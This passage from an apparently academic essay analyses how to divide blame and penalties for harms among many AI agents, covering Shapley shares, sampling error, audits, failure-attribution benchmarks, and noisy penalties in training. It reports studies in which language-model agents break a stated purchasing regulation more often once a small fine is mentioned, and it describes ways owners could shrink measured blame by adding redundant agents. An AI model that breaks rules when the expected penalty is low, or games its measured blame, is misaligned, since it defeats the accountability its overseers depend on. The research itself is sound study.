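Researchers usually compare methods of estimating blame by their average error. Kaplow warns against treating accuracy as a goal in itself, pointing out that a legal system could avoid all errors in its judgments by judging no cases. In his view, accuracy is valuable for its effect on behaviour, and an authority should spend no more on it than that effect is worth.

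At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per evaluation, dividing the harm among 1,000 agents by binary search costs about $1,000 with 1,000 orders and $384,000 with 384,000 orders, which makes the estimate about 20 times as precise. For risk-neutral agents that pay in proportion to their estimated shares, the expected penalty difference is $660 in both cases, so the extra $383,000 adds no deterrence. With a $660 deposit, the extra orders raise the average charge from $417 to $647, but settling accounts over many incidents would have much of the same effect at far lower cost.

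Accuracy is worth more when owners can predict their agents' shares. Kaplow considers injurers who can pay to learn beforehand how much harm they would cause. Those who stand to gain a great deal will act anyway, and those who stand to gain very little will refrain, so neither group pays for the information. Only those in between pay for it and adjust their behaviour. For blame shares, these would be owners whose savings from carelessness are close to the likely penalty. If there are few such owners, exact shares will have little effect on behaviour.

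Owners may still want more accuracy than is useful to society. Kaplow and Shavell show that parties to a lawsuit often have too much incentive to spend money on proving the size of the damages. The same applies to blame shares that add up to the harm. If an estimate overcharges X in the ring by $55,000, X's owner would pay almost that much for a better one, but the correction would only move the $55,000 to the ring agents. The victim receives $660,000 either way, unless an overcharged agent can't pay its bill.

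Kaplow notes that the optimal penalty also includes the cost of adjudication, because a harmful act causes that cost as well as the harm. If blaming an agent requires thousands of reruns, the penalty for its owner should include their cost.

An authority could compute exact shares for a random subset of incidents and scale up the penalties, instead of roughly estimating the shares in every incident. If each incident has a one in ten chance of an audit, and agents in an audited incident pay ten times their share, the average penalty is the same as if the authority had computed every share exactly. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) shows that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment often doesn't give the right penalty. The rule can fail when careful conduct lowers the chance of punishment, as in the example of uncertain limits. Random audits avoid this problem because the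 chance of an audit doesn't depend on what the agent did.

Random audits aren't a good replacement for unbiased sampling. Suppose an agent is involved in 100 incidents among 1,000 agents, and the authority can afford 100,000 sampled orders in total. If the authority spreads the orders evenly across the incidents, the agent's total bill has a standard deviation of about 10%. If it instead audits each incident with a probability of one in ten and uses 10,000 orders per audit, the standard deviation rises to about 32%. The average bill is the same, but choosing incidents at random adds risk without reducing the sampling error in the total.

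Audits are more useful when the approximate method is biased, as a search for degrees of responsibility can be. The authority can then charge the estimate after every incident and use audits to correct it. With a one in ten chance of an audit, X in the ring would pay the covering method's $132,000 each time and, after an audit, another $330,000, which is ten times the shortfall. The average is the correct $165,000. The highest charge is $462,000, compared with $1.65 million if X paid only after audits, so it is less likely to exceed what the owner can pay. X also pays something after every incident, which matters if owners respond more to the probability of a penalty than to its size.

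The audit needs a method free of the bias, such as an integer programming solver when the rule for the harm is known. For hundreds of language-model agents, where the evaluator can only use reruns, an audit would correct the low-compute estimate only to the extent that the better estimate was accurate.

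## Blame computed from estimated behaviour

The argument that random error leaves deterrence intact requires estimates that are right on average. Sampled Shapley shares are right on average if every evaluation is correct. But an evaluation depends on what the other agents would have done, and an evaluator often has to infer that from a limited record of what they did. If the inference is wrong, sampling more orders of the agents reduces the random error but still gives the wrong shares.

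Triantafyllou and colleagues examined this problem in a 2021 study of teams that act over many steps. They also found that an agent's exact Shapley blame can rise when the agent behaves better, so one incentive problem remains even if the evaluator knows everything.

### Five ways to divide a team's loss

In their setting, each agent chooses an action at every step, and the team receives a reward that depends on the joint action and the state of the environment. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $J$ be the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\pi^b$ be the policies the agents actually followed. The blame game is then

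$$v(S)=\max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S})-J(\pi^b),$$

which is the most that group $S$ could have gained by changing its policies while the other agents kept theirs. For the whole team, $v(N)$ is the total loss.

This comparison considers only results. In one example, a driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash that follows. The other driver keeps to the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The formula puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law, whereas a legal standard of care would do the opposite.

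The study compares the Shapley and Banzhaf values with three other methods:

- **Marginal contribution** charges each agent the loss it could have avoided alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without charging any group more than the loss that group could have avoided.
- **Average participation**, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, goes through every non-empty group and splits the loss it could have avoided equally among its members, leaving out agents that never make a difference to any group. An agent's blame is the total of its portions divided by the number of groups.

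### How better behaviour can raise an agent's blame

Suppose a leak will cost $660,000 unless one of two agents closes it, and either could close it completely. If neither acts, each has a Shapley share of $330,000. Suppose instead that agent 1 applies a partial patch, which reduces the loss to $363,000 but locks agent 2 out of the system. Agent 2 can no longer make a difference, so its share is zero and agent 1 pays the whole $363,000. The patch saves $297,000 but raises agent 1's penalty by $33,000.

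This happens because agent 1's policy also affects what agent 2 could have done. Without the patch, agent 1's marginal contribution is $660,000 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, because agent 2 has already closed the leak. With the patch, it is $363,000 whichever position it joins in.

Apart from the story and the dollar amounts, this is the example Triantafyllou and colleagues use to prove an impossibility theorem. No method can have all four of these properties:

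- The shares add up to the loss (efficiency).
- Agents with equal effects get equal shares (symmetry).
- An agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
- An agent never gets more blame for adopting a policy that makes the joint outcome better (performance monotonicity).

The first two properties require charging agent 1 $330,000 when neither agent acts, and the first and third require charging it $363,000 when it applies the patch. Performance monotonicity forbids this increase. Unlike Holmström's result about teams, the theorem covers rules that take into account what each agent did.

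| Method | Agent 1 does nothing | Agent 1 applies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Banzhaf | $330,000 | $363,000 |
| Max-efficient rationality | $0 to $660,000 | $363,000 |
| Marginal contribution | $660,000 | $363,000 |
| Average participation | $330,000 | $242,000 |

Max-efficient rationality gives a range in the first column because it fixes only the total there. Of the five methods, only marginal contribution is always performance-monotone. The best result an agent could have achieved, given what the others did, doesn't depend on its own policy, so its blame falls by exactly the loss it prevents. But if neither agent acts, the two charges total $1.32 million, twice the loss.

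Average participation has a weaker guarantee. An agent's charge can't rise when it behaves better, as long as the same agents could have made a difference before and after the change. The patch breaks this condition by locking agent 2 out. Agent 1's charge still falls here, but it would have risen to $352,000 if the patch had reduced the loss only to $528,000.

### The gridworld and the graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a gridworld where two agents steer one vehicle across a board, and some squares carry penalties. The first agent drives and sometimes ignores the penalties. The second can override it for a small penalty, and uses a model of how the first agent drives to decide when to do so. The team does best when this model is correct, so the second agent should get the least blame in that case. It did under marginal contribution, max-efficient rationality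 and average participation, but not under the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Under those two, an agent with a supervisory role could have reduced its blame by acting on a false model of the agent it supervised.

The other environment, a graph with an upper and a lower level, tests harms that only several agents together can prevent. Four agents choose a level at each step, and the team gains a point if enough of them choose the lower level and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. The agents have weights from 1 to 4, and the lower level needs a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents. The total blame as a percentage of the loss follows from these numbers:

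| Agents needed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 125% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Marginal contribution reliably rewards better behaviour, but it charges agents nothing when none of them could have prevented the harm alone. Average participation charges them something in that case, but often too little. In the earlier example, where eleven agents all skip an $80,000 check, it charges each agent about $30,000, which is half the agent's Shapley share.

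### Policies inferred from a record

The charges so far assume that the evaluator knows every agent's policy. If it has to estimate the policies, the blame it computes can be biased even when the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose agent B sends each risky payment to one of two queues, and agent A checks one queue. If A checks the wrong one, the payment causes a $660,000 loss. Both choose at random with equal probability, so the expected loss is $330,000. Neither could have reduced it alone, because any queue one agent picked would match the other's choice only half the time. Together they could have avoided the whole loss by agreeing on a queue, so each has a Shapley share of $165,000.

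The evaluator can read A's rule in its code, but has to estimate B's from ten past payments. If six of them went to one queue, whichever it was, it looks as though A could have caught 60% of the payments by always checking that queue. A's share then rises to $198,000 and B's falls to $132,000. Any departure from an even split raises A's share, so the errors don't cancel. Averaged over all possible samples of ten payments, A's share is about $206,000 and B's about $124,000. With 100 payments, A's average falls to about $178,000. A longer record reduces the bias, but more computation on the same record doesn't.

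Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the uncertainty as a set of policies that are all consistent with the record. They then compare three ways to estimate Shapley blame:

- A point estimate treats the best guess about the policies as if it were true.
- A valid estimate uses the policies in the set under which the team performed best. The total blame then can't exceed the true loss, but one agent may still pay too much.
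- A Blackstone-consistent estimate charges each agent the lowest share it would have under any policies in the set.

The last one, Blackstone consistency, means that uncertainty never raises an agent's blame above what full knowledge would give. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

If the evaluator in the payment example allows for an error of ten percentage points around the observed 60%, the range runs from 50% to 70% and just includes B's true rate of 50%. A's lowest share is then $165,000, which is correct, and B's is $99,000. Neither agent overpays, but the charges fall $66,000 short of the expected loss. This protection against overpaying is guaranteed only if the range includes the true rate. With ten payments, a ten-point margin excludes the true rate about a third of the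 time. A thirty-point margin includes it about 98% of the time but reduces B's charge to $33,000.

In the experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the largest possible error in the estimated policies. Point estimates typically over-blamed an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Blackstone-consistent estimates never over-blamed anyone, but they assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. The valid estimate assigned more total blame than the Blackstone-consistent one, but it sometimes over-blamed an agent. The Blackstone-consistent estimate also needed more computation, taking about 92 seconds in the graph environment compared with 2 for the point estimate.

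They then made all five methods Blackstone-consistent. Average participation stayed closest to its exact values, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, even when the uncertainty was small. Marginal contribution is the only one of the five that always rewards better behaviour. Its estimate takes the least the team could have achieved with the agent at its best and subtracts the most the team might actually have achieved, so a little uncertainty about the other agents can outweigh anything one agent could have added.

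### How much of each property survives

The study's Theorem 3 bounds how far an approximate method can depart from the properties of the exact one. It assumes that the absolute errors in the agents' blame add up to at most $\epsilon$ in every situation. Properties that concern a single situation, such as efficiency and symmetry, then hold to within $\epsilon$. Properties that compare two situations, such as performance monotonicity, hold to within $2\epsilon$, because the estimate may be too low in one and too high in the other.

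This gives a lower limit on the expected penalty difference. If an agent's exact blame is $50,000 lower when it is careful, and no estimate is off by more than $20,000, its estimated blame is at least $10,000 lower. If estimates can be off by $30,000, the agent could pay up to $10,000 more for being careful. The limit helps only when the exact method already rewards care. The Shapley value sometimes doesn't, and accurate estimates of it will then have the same fault.

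The theorem bounds the combined error of all the agents, which can be large even if each error is small. With 1,000 agents and errors of $66 each, $\epsilon$ is $66,000. Only an agent's own error affects its incentive, so its penalty difference can be off by at most $132.

### Sparing the innocent or keeping penalties large

An authority that must act on uncertain evidence can choose estimates that never over-blame or estimates that keep the total penalty close to the harm. The first choice protects careful agents from unfair charges and avoids the loss of deterrence that mistaken fines can cause.

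The objection to cautious estimates is that lower penalties encourage bad behaviour, as Triantafyllou and colleagues warn in an appendix to their 2021 study. An equal reduction for careful and careless conduct doesn't change deterrence. But if an agent would owe nothing when careful, any reduction in its charge for carelessness weakens deterrence by the full amount. If such an agent should owe $165,000 for carelessness but the cautious estimate is $33,000, it will skip any precaution that costs more than $33,000.

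A fuller record is a better remedy than raising all penalties, because it narrows the set of plausible policies and so reduces both over-blaming and under-blaming. Multiplying all penalties by five would restore B's charge in the payment example, but A, whose estimate was already correct, would then pay $825,000. Robustness to error isn't enough to recommend a method either. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method which blames nobody is perfectly robust and has all their basic properties except efficiency.

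### Finding the responsible agent in a log

An evaluator of language-model agents often has only a log of what they wrote and did. Several research groups have tested whether a language model can read such a log and name the agent responsible for a failure. The model has to name only one agent per failure, which is simpler than dividing the blame among several.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and hold responsible the agent that made the earliest one. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time for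 automatically generated teams and 12% for a hand-built one. A different method was best at finding the exact step, and it was right 14.2% of the time.

Current models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of failures by generated teams and 82% of failures by the hand-built team. Two other models had the best results for naming the exact step, at 52% and 39%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so differences of a few points mean little.

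They also found that small models hold more information about the mistake than their answers show. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in 48% of the generated teams' failures, while the model itself found it in at most 14% when asked. Some errors may therefore be avoidable without a better log, although a classifier trained on labelled failures could also have learned where mistakes usually occur.

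Reliable blame also depends on how complete the record is. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with logs of everything each agent received and produced. They judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be settled reliably from outputs alone.

| Evidence given to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
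| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs helped judges identify the agent at fault far more than rerunning the system did. These figures are for judges that knew the correct answer to the task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people investigating real failures often don't know it. When judges didn't have the answer, their accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

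The labels themselves are open to dispute. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would hold the first agent responsible if correcting the invention would have led to success. Chen and colleagues would choose the fact-checking agent, because the run could still have been saved until the check failed. The same answer from a judge could be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

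*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by counting reasonable answers as wrong. Experts may disagree less about which agent to charge, since they can choose different steps by the same agent. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who each chose one agent and one step, agreed more often on the agent than on the step.

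### The effect of naming the wrong agent

We can use the accuracy figures to calculate expected penalty differences. Suppose a judge names one agent in a team of five, and an authority charges that agent the full $660,000. If the judge names the responsible agent with probability $a$, and its mistakes fall equally on the other four, each of those four has a probability $b=(1-a)/4$ of paying for a failure it didn't cause.

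If an agent's care would prevent the failure, the agent pays nothing when careful and an average of $660,000 × $a$ when careless. If another agent would cause a similar failure anyway, the careful agent may still be charged by mistake, so care reduces its average payment by only $660,000 × $(a-b)$.

| Accuracy by agent | Care prevents the failure | Another agent causes it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 53.5% | $353,000 | $276,000 |
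| 65.9% | $435,000 | $379,000 |
| 82.1% | $542,000 | $512,000 |

In both cases, misidentification weakens deterrence without reversing it. Deterrence would reverse in the second case if the judge were more likely to name an agent when it was careful than when it was careless. A random guess names each agent with probability 20%, so in the second case being careful would not change an agent's chance of being named.

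The judge is more accurate for some kinds of mistake than others, so an authority that knew its accuracy couldn't compensate by raising every penalty by the same factor. In one of the systems Chen and colleagues tested, the judge found the exact step for 8% of mistakes made early in a run and 52% of those made late. Early mistakes are often planning errors, whose effects appear only later. If a $660,000 penalty applied only when the judge found the right step, the expected penalty would be about $53,000 for an early mistake and $343,000 for a late one.

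Adding up charges over many incidents reduces the effect of random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that, across all the hand-built team's failures, each of their three methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible, despite many errors in single cases. But if a judge regularly misses planning errors, the planner's total will stay too low however many incidents are added.

Even perfect labels would not give blame shares. In the earlier example where six agents all skip a $150,000 check, every omission is decisive, so the first agent to act would pay the full $660,000 instead of its $110,000 Shapley share. This could deter better. If the agents always act in the same order, the first one knows it will pay, and even at 53.5% accuracy its expected penalty of $353,000 is more than the check costs. With surplus causes, no single mistake is decisive, so the authority would have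 nobody to charge.

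## How AI agents respond to noisy penalties

A judge that names the right agent only two-thirds of the time still leaves an agent worse off on average for being careless than for taking care. But this deters only agents that respond to the average penalty, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. A penalty can still affect their behaviour if a developer uses it to lower the agent's reward in training, if someone tells the agent about it in its instructions, or if the developer or operator pays it and changes the agent in response.

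### Training on a noisy penalty

Suppose an agent skips its safety check with probability $q$. Skipping saves an amount $g$ and raises the average penalty by $\Delta$, the expected penalty difference. A policy-gradient method runs the agent many times and, after each run, makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If one parameter controls $q$ through the standard logistic function, its average update is

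$$q(1-q)(g-\Delta).$$

Training makes the agent more careful on average whenever $\Delta$ exceeds $g$, which is also the condition for deterring a risk-neutral agent. If the error in the penalty averages zero after each action, it does not change the average update.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise with a zero average leaves the average update unchanged in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, when agents act over many steps. The noise does add variance to the updates, but at most a constant times $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $K$ is the number of runs. The theorem assumes that the noise doesn't depend on what the agent did. Sampled blame shares break this assumption, because an agent that is never pivotal has no sampling error and a careless one does. The average update is still correct, since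 that requires only that the error average zero after each action, but the formula for the variance no longer applies exactly.

Even if penalties are correct on average, training can make an agent less careful. When there are few incidents, the agent may by chance receive its largest penalties after acting carefully.

### More incidents or more orders

Suppose an agent's share of a $660,000 harm is 0.0015 when it is careless and 0.0005 when it is more careful, so $\Delta$ is $660. A developer wants enough incidents to detect this difference at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding it. For each action, that takes

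$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{0.001^2}$$

incidents, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the two estimated shares. With $m$ sampled orders per incident, these variances are about $0.0015/m$ and $0.0005/m$, so $n$ is about $15{,}700/m$.

| Orders per incident | Incidents per action, constant shares | Total orders | Incidents per action, varying shares | Total orders |
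|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,700 | 15,700 | 15,700 | 15,700 |
| 100 | 157 | 15,700 | 173 | 17,300 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 18 | 180,000 |

If the true shares are the same in every incident, the developer needs about 16,000 orders per action, however they are divided among incidents. The last two columns assume that the true shares also vary between incidents with a standard deviation of 0.001, for example because other agents behave differently each time. More orders per incident can't reduce that variation, so the developer needs fewer orders in total when they are spread over many incidents.

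Timor and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a fixed budget of reward labels. If doubling the spending on a label halves its noise variance, a few precise labels work as well as many rough ones. If some noise remains however much the developer spends on a label, many rough labels are better.

The budget covers only the labels, not the incidents themselves. In the varying case, if simulating one incident takes as much computation as sampling 1,000 orders, the most efficient plan is to sample 1,000 orders per incident. Real incidents are rare and harmful, so a developer that learns from them should estimate each one's shares precisely. A developer also can't choose how often a deployed agent is careless. If the agent skips the check in 1% of incidents, collecting 16 careless examples takes about 1,600 incidents.

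Blame shares can be less precise when the agents run on the same model and face the same choice. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model all skip the check, and the developer adds up their updates. The copies' sampled shares add up to the whole harm, so their errors cancel and a single sampled order gives the same total update as exact shares. The errors don't cancel when agents face different choices. In the ring example, overcharging X by $55,000 changes what the model learns about holding an administrator's password, and the matching undercharge changes what it learns about holding part of a key.

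### How training turns noise into bias

More runs can't remove a bias in the reward. Timor and colleagues show that the bias shifts the average update by the gradient of its expected value, so overcharging every action by the same amount has no effect. But if an estimator charges careful agents 0.0004 too much and careless ones 0.0004 too little, the share difference shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0002, and $\Delta$ falls from $660 to $132 however many incidents the developer uses.

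Unbiased estimates can become biased when a training algorithm transforms them. Developers often limit rewards to keep updates stable. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. If a developer did this with penalties based on 1,000 sampled orders, an agent with a share of 0.001 would get −1 in 63% of incidents and one with a share of 0.005 would get it in 99%. The second agent's average penalty would be only 1.6 times the first's, although its share of the blame is five times as large.

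Many methods for training language models divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of runs. If half the runs are careless and only the penalty varies, exact blame shares put the average rewards for careful and careless runs 2 standard deviations apart. Estimating the shares from 1,000 sampled orders per incident reduces this gap to 0.89, and using one order reduces it to 0.03. The average update still favours care but is much smaller. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the standard deviation rises with it.

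If a pass-or-fail checker passes bad work with probability $\rho_0$ and fails good work with probability $\rho_1$, the average difference in reward between good and bad work is multiplied by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, just as mistaken verdicts shrink the expected penalty difference in court. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to correct the average update by dividing by this factor. If both error rates are 40%, the factor is 0.2, so the division multiplies the variance by 25. The paper also proposes reweighting the updates, which restores their average direction without the division. That would not be enough for an agent that is also rewarded for saving money, because the penalty part of the update would still be too small relative to the savings part.

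Researchers often use learned estimates to reduce noise. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* estimates how each altered run would have ended. It can simulate the run to its end, or stop early and use a neural network to predict the remaining reward. A setting called $\lambda$ mixes the two, ranging from 0, which relies on the prediction after one step, to 1, which uses only simulation. Lower values reduce the variance but carry more of the network's errors into the shares. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes methods that rely on a language model's judgment instead. In one, the model reads the agents' full history and assesses each agent's contribution. In another, it writes the program that computes the scores. Any systematic mistake in that judgment biases training.

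When agents learn at the same time, they also change each other's situation, so past penalties go out of date even if they were accurate when charged. In the example where any 500 of 1,000 agents can cause the harm, a careless agent pays $660 on average when all 1,000 are careless. If only 500 are careless, each pays $1,320. If 499 are careless, the harm doesn't happen and nobody pays. If all the agents learn from the same batch of incidents and start doing the $400 check, the penalties stop. Each agent can then save $400 by skipping the check, and if they all learn this, the harm returns.

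### Shapley values as training rewards

Researchers have trained agents on estimated Shapley values for years, usually to reward contributions to a team. In *Shapley Q-value*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict each agent's marginal contribution to a group. The networks learn to make the agents' estimated shares add up to the team's actual reward. Because training compares only the total with the data, the networks can fit the data while dividing the reward wrongly among the agents.

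In one test, cars must cross road junctions without colliding. Wang and colleagues used a single sampled group for each estimate and measured the percentage of attempts without a collision:

| Training method | Up to 5 cars | Up to 10 cars | Up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners (IDDPG) | 93.1 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| Shared team reward (MADDPG) | 93.7 | 87.9 | 84.2 |
| Counterfactual credit (COMA) | 93.0 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
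| Shapley Q-value | 93.3 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

COMA compares the result of an agent's action with the average result of its possible actions, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. The Shapley method did 2.8 percentage points better than the shared reward with up to 20 cars and 0.5 points worse with up to 5. The independent learners did much worse with more cars, and Wang and colleagues note that such methods have no guaranteed rate of convergence when there are many agents. The larger tests also had more complex roads, so agents learning at the same time may not be the only cause of the drop.

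Wang and colleagues tested the effect of sampling error in a task where three agents had to reach three targets. Sampling more groups per estimate made training faster, but sampling just one led to nearly the same final performance. This fits the theory that unbiased noise slows learning without changing what the agent learns on average. But the extra samples came from the same neural network, so the test didn't vary the network's own errors.

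In a third task, three predators chased one prey. The correlation between a predator's estimated share and its closeness to the prey (one divided by the distance) was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the shares were fair. Comparing the shares with Shapley values computed from simulated runs would have been a stronger test, and it was feasible because three predators form only eight groups.

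In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Li, Kuang and colleagues replaced the actions of absent agents with a default action and used a network to predict the result. They report that, with five samples per estimate, their method outperformed earlier ones in the video game StarCraft II, especially in harder scenarios. *SHAQ* (2021) also learns Shapley-based values and uses StarCraft as a test.

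Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* that poor estimates can leave some agents with too little reward for a long time and make training unstable. Their method divides half the team's reward equally and the other half by sampled Shapley values, like a basic salary with a performance bonus. The equal half limits the damage from a bad estimate but also weakens the incentive. If an authority divided the $660,000 harm this way among 1,000 careless agents, each would pay $660. An agent that did the $400 check would still pay $330, so the check would save it only $330.

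For language-model agents, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains one model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. SHARP's formula removes one worker at a time and takes the difference in the result, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes it as sampling groups of agents. Because workers are removed one at a time, two that independently find the same answer can both get zero credit. After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the remaining work could be redundant or neutral, but these credits can't separate the two, since redundant work can get zero credit just as neutral work does.

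SHARP scored an average of 32.56 on four sets of questions, 1.75 points above MATPO, the best method with a shared reward. SHARP also rewards valid tool use, so its way of assigning credit may not explain the whole gain. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones set to zero, so noise in those credits biases the planner's credit upward. For example, if the original run and the run without a worker each independently had a 50% chance of success, that worker's credit would average zero, but it would count as 0.25 on average when calculating the planner's credit.

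### Agents that know about the penalty

An agent can also respond to a penalty without training. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some prompts also described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine.

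An agent that cared only about average cost would choose the uncertified supplier with or without this fine, because a fine of $2,400 that might never come is worth less than a certain saving of $2,400. Most models instead followed the rule when the prompt stated it as a command and mentioned no fine. Adding the small fine often made them less likely to comply. Five of the models show the effect most clearly:

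| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study in which parents picked up their children late from daycare more often after it introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Another possible explanation is that the models assumed stricter enforcement until the prompt indicated otherwise. Under either explanation, mentioning the penalty moved the models closer to weighing it against the gain from breaking the rule, as deterrence theory assumes, and this led them to break the rule more often.

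Not every model weighed the expected fine against the cost of complying. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command, with or without the small fine, and complied at least 84% of the time under the neutral wording. When the prompt called the rule optional but described a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine, complying was cheaper on average, yet Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time. Each condition had only 25 runs per model, so individual percentages are imprecise. The audit's likelihood and the size of the fine also rose together, so it is impossible to tell whether the models responded to the likelihood, the size or the product of the two.

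News of individual cases had a large effect on compliance. With the small fine, learning that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another agent had escaped an audit lowered Nemotron's compliance by 41 points and Grok's by 28. Estimating blame shares by sampling would produce many similar escapes, because some careless agents would pay nothing by chance. Agents that hear about these escapes might become less careful even though the average charge is correct.

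An agent may also have to infer its average penalty from past charges. If each charge comes from one sampled order, an agent with a share of 0.001 has a 99% chance of being charged nothing ten times in a row, and would learn almost nothing about the expected penalty from those charges. With 1,000 orders per charge, the average of ten charges would usually be within about $200 of the correct $660.

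*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that letting language-model agents punish one another in a public goods game lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. In a human study, allowing punishment raised them by about 12 tokens. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment. That makes contributing less attractive, so the theory would predict the fall in contributions, but the comparison doesn't prove that misdirected punishment caused it.

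In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents nearly always punished the right targets. Defectors still took over when the prompt did not specify the size of the punishment, but higher stated penalties led all the agents to adopt a cooperative strategy. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a game where agents choose each round whether to join a group whose members can sanction one another, so an agent can avoid sanctions by staying out.

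None of these studies varies the error in blame shares, and no published experiment on language-model agents appears to do so. A direct test would vary the number of sampled orders used to calculate each charge, keep the average charges for careful and careless agents fixed, and measure how often the agents do the safety check.

### Owners and operators

When a developer or operator pays the penalty, the earlier analysis of risk aversion, caps and thresholds applies to that company. If one company owns all the agents involved, errors in dividing the blame don't change what it owes. For example, OpenAI would owe the same total for the attack on Hugging Face however an evaluator divided the blame among its 700 agents. The shares would still matter if OpenAI used them to decide which agents to retrain or restrict.

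When there are several owners, those with the fewest agents face the most noise relative to what they owe. If 1,000 equally blameworthy agents share the $660,000 harm and the evaluator samples 1,000 orders, an owner of 100 agents owes $66,000, with a standard deviation of about $6,300. An owner of one agent owes $660, with a standard deviation of about $660. Caps and risk aversion would therefore affect small owners most.

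An operator can also respond by restricting an agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists rejecting an agent's outputs, choosing it less often for valuable transactions and excluding it from the network. These measures can prevent harm even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives, but they usually start at a threshold, so random error in the estimated shares can trigger them. For example, if 1,000 agents were equally to blame and an operator estimated their shares from 1,000 sampled orders, excluding every agent whose estimated share was at least three times the average would remove about 80 of them.

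## Agents that can change their measured share

The argument that unbiased error is harmless assumes that an agent can't influence the error in its estimated share. But the agent's owner may be able to, for example by keeping poor records. The owner may also be able to change the true share without reducing the harm, for example by running redundant copies. Better estimates can prevent owners from exploiting errors, but they don't help when the true share has changed.

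### Recruiting more agents

Suppose a $660,000 harm needs six agents and exactly six take part. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/6. If five more agents join in, each agent's degree of responsibility falls to 1/6 and its Shapley share to 1/11, as in the eleven-agent example, although the harm is the same. Each original agent's charge drops from $660,000 to $110,000 under the degree of responsibility, and from $110,000 to $60,000 under the Shapley value.

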